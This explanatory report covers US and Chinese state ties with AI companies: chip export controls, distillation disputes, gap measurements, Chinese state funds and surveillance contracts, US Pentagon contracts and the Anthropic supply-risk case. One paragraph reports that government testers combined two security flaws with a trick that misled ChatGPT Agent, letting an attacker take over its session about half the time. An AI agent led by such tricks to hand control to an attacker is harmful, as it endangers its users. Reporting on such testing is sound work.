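# Government-industry AI alliances in China and the United States, and their technology-transfer disputes

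## What the two countries are competing over

China and the United States are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). In both countries private companies build most of the systems, and the government supports them with money, contracts, research and favourable rules. Both governments regard AI as a source of economic and military strength. American officials accuse Chinese companies of stealing, smuggling or copying American technology, while Chinese officials complain that the United States refuses to sell China chips and other goods to hold back a competitor.

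Most of these disputes concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a company's computers first adjust these numbers until the model predicts text well, then adjust them further by letting the model attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. The file is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, so the leading American companies keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to the answers. Several leading Chinese companies instead publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

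### The inputs to a frontier model

Training takes many thousands of specialised chips working together. A chip is a physical object that only one owner can have at a time. It can be bought or smuggled, but customs officers can also stop it. Stealing the design of an advanced chip helps little without a factory that can make it, and very few factories can. This makes chips the easiest input for a government to withhold. The United States does so through export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls. It sets the thresholds of computing power above which a chip needs a licence and keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations that may receive US technology only under licence. A company that cannot buy the chips may still rent time on them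 over a network, which is known as remote access.

Hardware is the clearest American advantage, though it has limits, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks*, which compares the two countries along seven dimensions. Part of China's difficulty is software. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, said in an interview that Chinese-made chips often use different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each (quoted in *China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026, in the state-owned China Daily). The chip shortage also affects more of the training process than it once did. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, an essay on why American models have pulled ahead again, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) points out that a model learning to work on its own must attempt tasks repeatedly in real or simulated software.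 A company that uses clever design to make the first stage of training cheaper can still be short of chips for this one.

Chips need electricity, which a country cannot get by copying or smuggling. It has to build power stations and transmission lines, or its companies have to do their computing elsewhere. JPMorganChase describes energy as a growing advantage for China, and export controls on chips do not reduce it.

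Data is harder to restrict. Much of the text in a training set comes from the public internet, and companies in both countries can collect it. But Qi argues that the most valuable material has changed, and that for a hard programming job it is now the full record of how a strong model reads the existing code, finds the fault, runs tests and recovers from its own mistakes. A company can obtain such records by giving tasks to another company's model and saving the outputs. Training a model on them is a form of distillation, which uses one model's outputs to give another some of its abilities. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it, which American companies say Chinese companies have done with theirs. Because the American companies sell their models' answers to the public, they can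 withhold this data only by identifying the customers who are collecting it.

China may have an advantage in some kinds of data. Qi expects the country's factories to supply useful data for robotics. Qi also sees a strength in the video platforms of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, but acknowledges that no public evidence shows ByteDance training its video generator on users' clips.

Algorithms and know-how include the model's design, the thousands of smaller decisions that make training work, and the record of what failed. Researchers publish much of this, and readers in either country may use it. Companies guard the rest as trade secrets, which are valuable business information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. After a theft of know-how, both the thief and the owner have it, and no court can make the thief's engineers forget what they have read. A competitor who reaches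 the same result independently has not stolen anything. Ideas have also travelled in both directions. Qi credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with original technical work and observes that American companies have absorbed Chinese methods for making models cheaper to run. However, Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told China Daily that China needs more breakthroughs that begin there and fewer improvements on existing approaches.

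Much know-how is never written down, so both countries compete for skilled people. Employers can attract them with pay, and governments can use visas and travel rules to keep them in or out. An engineer who changes jobs may lawfully take along general skill and experience, but not the former employer's files or trade secrets. It is often hard to tell general skill from a trade secret.

### How far apart the two countries are

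In early December 2026 the strongest models available to the public were American. Qi found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held almost all of the top ten places on the ranking kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and that none of the ten models was Chinese. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47, but it was the strongest open-weight model in the world.

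In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured this lag in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale built for comparing models over time. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro stood at 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Fable 5.2, stood at 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, so China led the United States in open-weight models by about three months.

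The number grows by one each day until someone publishes a better open model, and it was only 64 on 4 November, when Moonshot released Kimi's weights. It measures the age of the closed model that Kimi equals, not the time Moonshot would need to catch up with Fable 5.2. Raschka notes that it also leaves out models that companies have built but not released.

The US government's own estimate was larger. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) used a method from the study of school examinations, item response theory, in which the models are the students and the tasks are the questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

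p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model has an even chance at a task exactly as difficult as the model is able. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then looked for the American model whose ability matched DeepSeek's. The match was OpenAI's GPT-5, about eight months old at the time. On CAISI's scale DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and the newest OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. Since every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds.

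In DeepSeek's own tests, the same model was only about two months behind. Most of the difference seems to come from the choice of tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published, they scored 44% and 78%. Other testers have also found larger gaps on private tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main index in October so that private questions or withheld answers made up 60% of it, the lead of closed models over open-weight ones grew from 3 points to 12. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers may tune their models to public tests, or the questions may end up in the training data. Some public tests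 have also become too easy to separate strong models. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% or more on CAISI's three mathematics tests.

This is a reason for caution about the smallest estimates. In October China Daily reported a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the performance gap had shrunk to about 3%, from 15% earlier in the year. A difference of a few per cent in test scores can represent several months of development, and the report predates the harder index. The technology news site The Decoder objected to CAISI's figures, arguing that the agency probably has a political agenda and that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap, not a widening one. It is therefore less certain that the gap is growing than that it exists. CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, which answers part of the objection, and Artificial Analysis is a private company with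 no stake in Washington's case.

According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen. Its separate count for open-weight models, covering the first months of 2026, found an average lag of four months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) implies a lag of about six months for that model, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June. Most estimates for 2026 fall between two and eight months, so the evidence supports saying only that Chinese models are some months behind.

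A model a few months old is good enough for many customers if it is cheap. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests than the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. China Daily reported that in the autumn a later DeepSeek model was the most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. China's strength is also spread across more labs. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions at the frontier, compared with a changing group of dozens in China. Qi is less confident about the Chinese position, because some OpenAI and Google models now compete on cost as well as ability.

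### What "state-backed" means

Each side describes the other's companies as arms of the state. This report calls a company state-backed if its government gives it capital, contracts, data or an official designation, regardless of who owns it. Many companies in both countries meet this definition, so how much backing a company receives matters more than whether it counts as state-backed.

| Degree of backing | What the government does | Example |
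|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Owns the company or holds a controlling share | China Telecom, a state-owned operator that trains its own language models |
| Investment | Buys a minority stake, or provides grants or cheap loans | Intel, the American chipmaker, in which the US government took a stake of about a tenth in 2025 |
| Contracts | Buys the company's products or services | OpenAI, which won a US Defense Department contract in 2025 |
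| Designation or data | Names the company to a national programme, or gives it public data or computing power | Alibaba, which China's science ministry chose in 2017 to lead a national platform for AI in city management |
| Regulation only | Sets rules that the company must follow | Any developer that receives none of the above, and so is not state-backed |

A company can be on several of these steps at once, and its position may change from year to year. It may also reject the description. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) mentions regulators' concerns about Alibaba's alleged ties to state entities, which the company denies. The 2017 designation doesn't prove those allegations, but it puts Alibaba on the scale even if they are false.

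A company's origins can also mislead. Researchers from Tsinghua, a public university, founded Z.ai in 2019, and its shares have traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. Neither fact shows how much support the company receives from the government now. The scale also does not measure obedience, because a government can have great power over a company it has never funded, through its laws or the threat of revoking a licence.

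### Why a dispute over property affects safety

Information about a model's dangers often reveals how the model works. A laboratory that explains why its safeguards failed, or at what point in training a model learned to write working cyberattacks, gives away part of its method, and a trade secret keeps its legal protection only while the owner guards it. Governments also hold back, because knowing what a rival's model can do is a form of intelligence. Allies can still test models together. In July 2026 the British and American testing bodies jointly examined an earlier Kimi model, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. Because GLM-5.2 has open weights, CAISI could download it and test it on its own servers, where it answered sensitive biological questions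 more readily than American models did. In the same study, CAISI measured the American models' full ability on versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. A Chinese testing body is unlikely to receive such versions while American companies suspect their Chinese competitors of copying the American models already on sale.

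## How the Chinese state works with its AI companies

Private shareholders own most of the companies behind China's best-known AI models, so officials cannot run them like a ministry. The government publishes plans stating its aims, gives chosen companies an official role, invests in some and buys from others. It also has legal powers over all of them.

### Plans and targets

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Its goal was to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. Business Standard's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017) reported an interim target of more than 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) in annual output by 2025. The target applied to the industry as a whole, not to individual companies, and served mainly as a signal to ministries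 and local governments, whose officials compete to promote the industries that Beijing favours.

The AI Plus initiative of August 2025 is mostly about getting people to use AI. The policy, which Georgetown University's research centre CSET translated as *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), sets a target "penetration rate" for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It does not define what the percentages are shares of, which leaves officials some room to declare success. The initiative promises AI companies more customers, long-term state capital, government purchasing and support for open-source projects. A later policy for manufacturing, also translated by CSET, calls for factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models. China has dozens of AI laboratories, so most would not supply one of these models.

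In March 2026, China's national legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlighted the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" to support AI and other advanced technology. In Euclera's translation, that promise covers chips, basic software and other weak points in China's supply chains, while AI as a whole appears under a separate heading for frontier science. The plan gives companies a larger role in deciding national research priorities. Companies that lead state projects are to have more freedom to choose the technical approach, pick their partners and divide the money. The plan also calls for stricter algorithm registration and security assessment.

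### The national team

In November 2017 the science ministry picked four companies to build "open innovation platforms", each in a different field, and the press called the companies the national team. The ministry added SenseTime in 2018 and ten more companies in August 2019. DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) describes what the government was supposed to give each of the first five companies access to.

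| Company | Field | What the government was to open |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Autonomous driving | Space to test vehicles |
| Alibaba | City management | City infrastructure, to monitor and upgrade |
| Tencent | Medical imaging | Public medical data |
| iFlytek | Speech | The judicial system |
| SenseTime | Computer vision | Surveillance systems |

A company applies for a particular field, and experts assembled by the ministry judge its technical ability and its plans. If it is chosen, it must share data and software with smaller companies and report to the ministry every year. It can also gain valuable access to state institutions. iFlytek, for instance, worked with the Shanghai courts on a system for handling cases.

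The title does not give a company a monopoly, and DigiChina found that many of the companies compete in each other's fields. South China Morning Post's *China to boost its 'national team'* reported that the industry ministry, too, planned to select up to three companies in each of 17 areas. Officials also coordinate companies, universities and local governments through industry alliances. A state-affiliated research centre cited by CSET counted 190 AI alliances in 2019, twice as many as in 2017.

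### Government guidance funds

A guidance fund invests public money in companies to earn a return and build up an industry. Most are limited partnerships in which a government agency, as general partner, makes the investment decisions and can veto a deal. The agency contributes tax revenue and the proceeds of land sales, and state-owned companies and state banks usually contribute as well. Many funds must invest in their own region or in particular industries.

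*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) identified 1,863 Chinese government funds with $912 billion between them. From 2000 to 2023 these funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI companies. The funds put 73% of their money into other funds, many of which invested in further funds. The researchers therefore followed the shareholdings through four layers, until they had linked more than 90% of the money to companies that make goods or provide services.

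That sum is much larger than the state's spending on frontier models because the researchers identified AI companies by searching business registrations for keywords such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation". Government funds favoured AI only slightly more than private funds did, putting 23% of their money into it compared with 21%.

Private funds clustered in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds were spread more evenly and were overrepresented in poorer ones. Before any investment, the companies chosen by private funds had produced three times as much software as those chosen by government funds. The government-backed companies then increased their output by about 500%, faster than the privately backed ones, though they still produced less in total. This is evidence that officials did not simply waste the money. But a company that starts with little software can grow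 quickly in percentage terms, and the funds may have picked companies that would have grown anyway. Beraja and colleagues leave open whether the returns justified the cost.

Some 4,115 of the AI companies received both government and private investment, and the government money came first in about 71% of cases. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when the money had come through another fund. The effect was strongest for companies that had produced little software. The researchers think private investors learn from the government's choice which companies fit its future policy. They say investors may also value the political connections, or the chance to profit from corruption.

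### Police contracts and government data

The government also buys from AI companies, and has been an important customer for facial recognition. Central and local authorities spent $2.1 billion on surveillance cameras between 2016 and 2020, according to a ChinaFile count cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021). A company that analyses the video for the police may be able to use it to train its own software. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

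*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tested whether such access helps companies develop products for private customers. It matched 7,837 facial-recognition companies to nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and found 28,023 police contracts involving at least one of the companies. Only 1,095 of the companies had won a government contract of any kind. It then counted each company's new products in the software register, using a language model to separate commercial products from those meant for government.

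Comparing companies that had police contracts with companies that did not would have been misleading, because a contract also brings money, reputation and connections. So the researchers compared police contracts with each other. They called a contract data-rich if the local area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. Their model was, in slightly simplified notation,

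yᵢₜ = Σₖ β₁ₖ Dᵢₜₖ Richᵢ + Σₖ β₂ₖ Dᵢₜₖ + αₜ + γᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of commercial products that company *i* had released by half-year *t*. Dᵢₜₖ is 1 if half-year *t* falls *k* half-years after the company's first police contract, and 0 otherwise; negative values of *k* cover the time before the contract. Richᵢ is 1 if the contract was data-rich, and 0 if it was data-scarce. αₜ removes changes that affected every company at the same time, γᵢ removes fixed differences between companies, and εᵢₜ is the remaining error. β₂ₖ is then the change around a data-scarce contract, and β₁ₖ is the extra change around a data-rich one.

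After three years, companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products (β₁ₖ) than those with data-scarce contracts, an increase of 20% on their earlier level. The standard error of 0.55 gives a plausible range of about 0.8 to 2.9 products. Companies with data-rich contracts had also released 2.9 more government products, an increase of 52%, so serving the police had not crowded out their commercial work. The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts, and the result held when the researchers controlled for contract size, local wealth and the company's earlier record.

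The evidence that government data helped these companies is therefore good but limited. The researchers measured cameras and did not observe what video each company received or kept. Their language model also identified the intended customer correctly only 72% of the time. The finding may not apply to companies that build language models, because those models are trained mainly on text and computer code, and police video is of little use for that training.

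### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of having the armed forces and the civilian economy share technology, people and facilities. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 took charge of a commission to direct it. Under the policy, an AI company might sell the army a product it already sells to businesses, or do research with a military university. The defence publisher Janes reports that the new five-year plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous systems, so the army's demand for such products is likely to grow.

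American officials worry that technology sold to a Chinese civilian company will reach the military. In January 2025 BIS put Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, on its Entity List, saying its research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The policy creates opportunities for military work, but its existence doesn't prove that a particular company has taken them. Governments outside China also buy from civilian AI companies. The US Defense Department, for example, has a contract with OpenAI.

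### What the law can require

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for a criminal investigation or to protect national security. The agencies must first follow an approval procedure. A company can report officials who abuse their powers, but the intelligence law gives it no procedure for challenging a request in court before complying.

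The Chinese government denies that it uses companies to spy abroad. Its foreign ministry said in 2023 that the government had never asked companies to break another country's laws by handing over data held there, and never would. Outsiders can hardly check this, because a company that received such a request would have to keep it secret.

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. They must keep trade secrets confidential, but the government can learn things that the company hides from its competitors. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

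### Zhipu

Zhipu's early investors included Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds (China Daily, 2026). The company raised about $558 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), Beijing's state-owned capital was among the eleven cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before a listing. No government body was among the five largest shareholders that the financial site etnet named for the day of the listing. They were Zhipu's chairman Liu Debing, with 20.8%, the venture capital firm Legend Capital, the Tsinghua computer scientist Tang Jie, and the internet companies Meituan and Ant Group.

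The state did not make the listing easy. Zhipu began preparing to list in Shanghai in April 2025, but Caixin Global (2026) reported that it turned to Hong Kong after the securities regulator did not respond. Zhipu needed the money because in the first half of 2025 it had lost 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million, and had spent 1.15 billion on computing. By September 2026 it could raise far more, and TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) reported that about $2 billion of the new money came from selling shares.

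Zhipu used to earn most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) reports that revenue for the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan, five times as much as a year earlier, and that 86.5% of it came from customers who use the models over the internet. Government offices can buy the models either way, so this split doesn't show how much revenue came from the state. But the growth came from a service that any developer can use, so Zhipu is unlikely to depend on a few large state contracts.

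Zhipu still has ties to local government. In October 2026, the financial site Eastmoney reported that a Zhipu subsidiary and a state investor in Hangzhou had set up a venture fund of 1 billion yuan, through which Zhipu now helps a local government invest in other companies.

The authorities could require Zhipu to change a public model's answers, explain its training methods or hand over stored customer data. They can also restrict exports of its technology. Customers can limit the risk to their data by running one of Zhipu's open-weight models on their own computers, so that Zhipu receives none of it. For customers who use its servers, China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) announced an option under which the company keeps no data. The government cannot obtain data that Zhipu has deleted, but the option protects customers only if Zhipu keeps its promise and the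 authorities do not order it to start storing data.

Other laboratories have different backers. Alibaba had invested in Moonshot and MiniMax as well as Zhipu by November 2023, according to the timeline in *Artificial Intelligence*, by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told staff at the end of 2025 that private markets were still a more efficient source of money than the stock exchange. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that paid for its early work.

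### Arms of the state or private rivals

Some of these companies have depended heavily on the state, and critics who call them arms of the state can point to this. The founder of a leading Chinese AI company said in 2019 that "government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us" (quoted by Beraja and colleagues). Government investors often invest before private ones. The national team also gave private companies access to sensitive public systems. DigiChina notes that China had traditionally reserved such partnerships for state-owned companies, and in its view the arrangement moved the private companies closer to the government's long-term goals.

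But the government opened those partnerships because the state-owned companies did not have the technology. It chose companies that already led their fields, and DigiChina thought they would probably have built similar platforms without a government plan. Moonshot and DeepSeek were both founded in 2023, after the ministry chose its team, and the state became involved with them after they had succeeded privately.

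The interests of companies and the state have also clashed. In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to start. In August 2023 China restricted access to Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing open models. MERICS notes that the restriction displeased the country's open-source developers. The state prevailed in both cases, but the conflicts indicate that the companies are not simply arms of the state.

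The evidence that Chinese AI companies depend on the state comes mainly from facial recognition, where the police had both the data and the budget. It is much weaker for the language-model companies at the centre of the current disputes, which have found private investors and paying customers. The state's legal powers apply equally to all of these companies, so a foreign business considering sending confidential files to a Chinese company's servers has reason to worry about the law even if the state owns no shares. Neither the law nor a list of shareholders shows whether Beijing directed a company to copy an American model.

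## How the US government works with its AI companies

Like China, the United States has a national plan for AI, *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. It contains more than 90 measures to speed up development, build data centres and sell American technology abroad, but it sets no output target and designates no national team. Leading American AI companies can raise money from private investors, so the government mostly offers them what investors cannot, such as building permits, federal land, classified work and diplomatic help with exports.

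### Land, energy and laboratories

Stargate is a private project with the government's endorsement. President Donald Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025, together with OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle. The companies said they intended to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. They and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, were to provide the initial equity. The federal government was to contribute no money, but Trump offered to use emergency powers to help the companies generate their own electricity. By September 2025 the partners had planned nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors, but had not yet built most of it.

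The government can do more for companies on land it owns. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for companies to build data centres and power plants. An executive order that month required agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly in the United States than in China, so a faster permit may be worth more to a developer than a grant.

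In November 2025 Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which requires the Energy Department to combine AI models with its supercomputers and its national laboratories' scientific data in a single research platform. The following month, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed memoranda of understanding with the department. Such memoranda state an intention to work together but do not commit anyone to spending a particular sum. The order also requires the department to vet the platform's users and write rules on trade secrets and who owns the results.

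### Shareholdings and exports

In August 2025 the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 433 million shares, or 9.9%, of Intel, one of the few companies able to make advanced chips in the United States. Intel was already expecting the money, of which $5.7 billion came from grants it had won but not yet received and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. The deal gives the government little say in how Intel is managed, because it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The government also received the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority control of its factories, which discourages the company from selling them.

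The government has also made some chip sales to China conditional on a share of the revenue. Elsewhere it encourages American companies to sell as much as possible. Another executive order of July 2025 required the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose export packages that combine chips, data centres, models and applications. Selected packages get diplomatic support and priority for government loans and guarantees. The government wants other countries to build their AI industries on American technology before Chinese companies can supply them.

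### Defence and intelligence contracts

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The four companies would compete for individual orders up to that ceiling, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025).

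The news site The Intercept sued for the contract papers and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to combat, brief officials on their models' performance, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and forecast the risks of their own future models. In return, they could receive test data for military tasks and briefings on operations, threats and future plans.

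Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this last duty creates a conflict of interest, because a company has reasons to emphasise some dangers and overlook others. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, notes that many of the systems are proprietary, so the Pentagon may not have the data it needs to check how they perform.

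The work soon moved to classified networks. A contract amendment of 27 February 2026 lets OpenAI place its engineers in military commands to help staff use its models. In May the Pentagon reached agreements covering classified networks with seven companies, which DW lists as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and the open-model developer Reflection. The Miami Herald reported that the department did not disclose the sums and that some formal contracts were still to come. That week, hundreds of Google employees had asked their chief executive to refuse classified work because they could not know what the military would do with the models.

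### What CAISI's testing agreements provide

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and directed it towards national security risks and American competitiveness.

The institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements give government testers access to major new models before and after release, and provide for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The testers concentrate on abilities that could help an attacker, especially in hacking and biology. For example, before OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, American and British testers gave it 40 hacking challenges. It solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best other model they tried.

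Tests after release can find faults in the product built around a model. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that misled the model could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

These agreements are voluntary. CAISI is not a regulator, and the published descriptions of the agreements mention no right to delay a release. If the testers find something alarming before a launch, they can tell the company, but the company decides what to do. China's security assessments, by contrast, are compulsory for some public services.

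Other parts of the US government may have more power over access to a model. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) mentions that on 30 June 2026 Anthropic resolved a separate dispute with the Trump administration over access to the company's model Fable.

### The conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic let military customers use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI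 makes possible.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if the company refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that can bar a supplier from sensitive military systems. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

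Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even where it had nothing to do with defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, had called Anthropic a hostile party. But on 4 March he emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

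Michael argued for the designation on the grounds that a supplier should not be able to interfere with military operations. In a memo, he argued that AI models are hard to inspect and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to the two limits. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) supported the government in court, arguing that a company may decline the government's business but cannot become embedded in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations.

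This is a good argument for changing supplier, which Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do, but a weaker one for calling the company a saboteur. Anthropic showed that it could not reach, alter or switch off a model once the military had installed it, and no one contradicted this. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than similar models. OpenAI says its agreement also prohibits mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The Commercial Dispatch reports that one company's agreement with the Pentagon includes language on human oversight and civil liberties. The exact wording may differ in ways that matter to the military, but these reports make it unlikely that the limits alone explain how the government treated Anthropic.

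Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for the company on most points on 27 August. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order the wider boycott by contractors. The ruling left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

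The second case concerned a 2018 procurement security law and went straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges declined to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they were reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the exclusion, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* had reported from the May hearing that the two judges in the majority thought the unpredictability of AI models, combined with distrust of the supplier,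 might be reason enough.

The two courts disagree mainly about how far judges should examine the government's reasons. Lin compared the official explanation with what officials had said and done at the time, and concluded that the explanation was a pretext. The appeals court largely left it to the defense secretary to weigh the risks of a new technology.

The rest of the government never fully joined the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In April the administration was already discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws in software. By June, agencies were eager to use the model, but the White House had not said whether they could, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban on Anthropic despite comments by Lutnick, and Curi (2026),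 in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as not entirely aligned. The Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers by 10 September, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the rest would soon follow.

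Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

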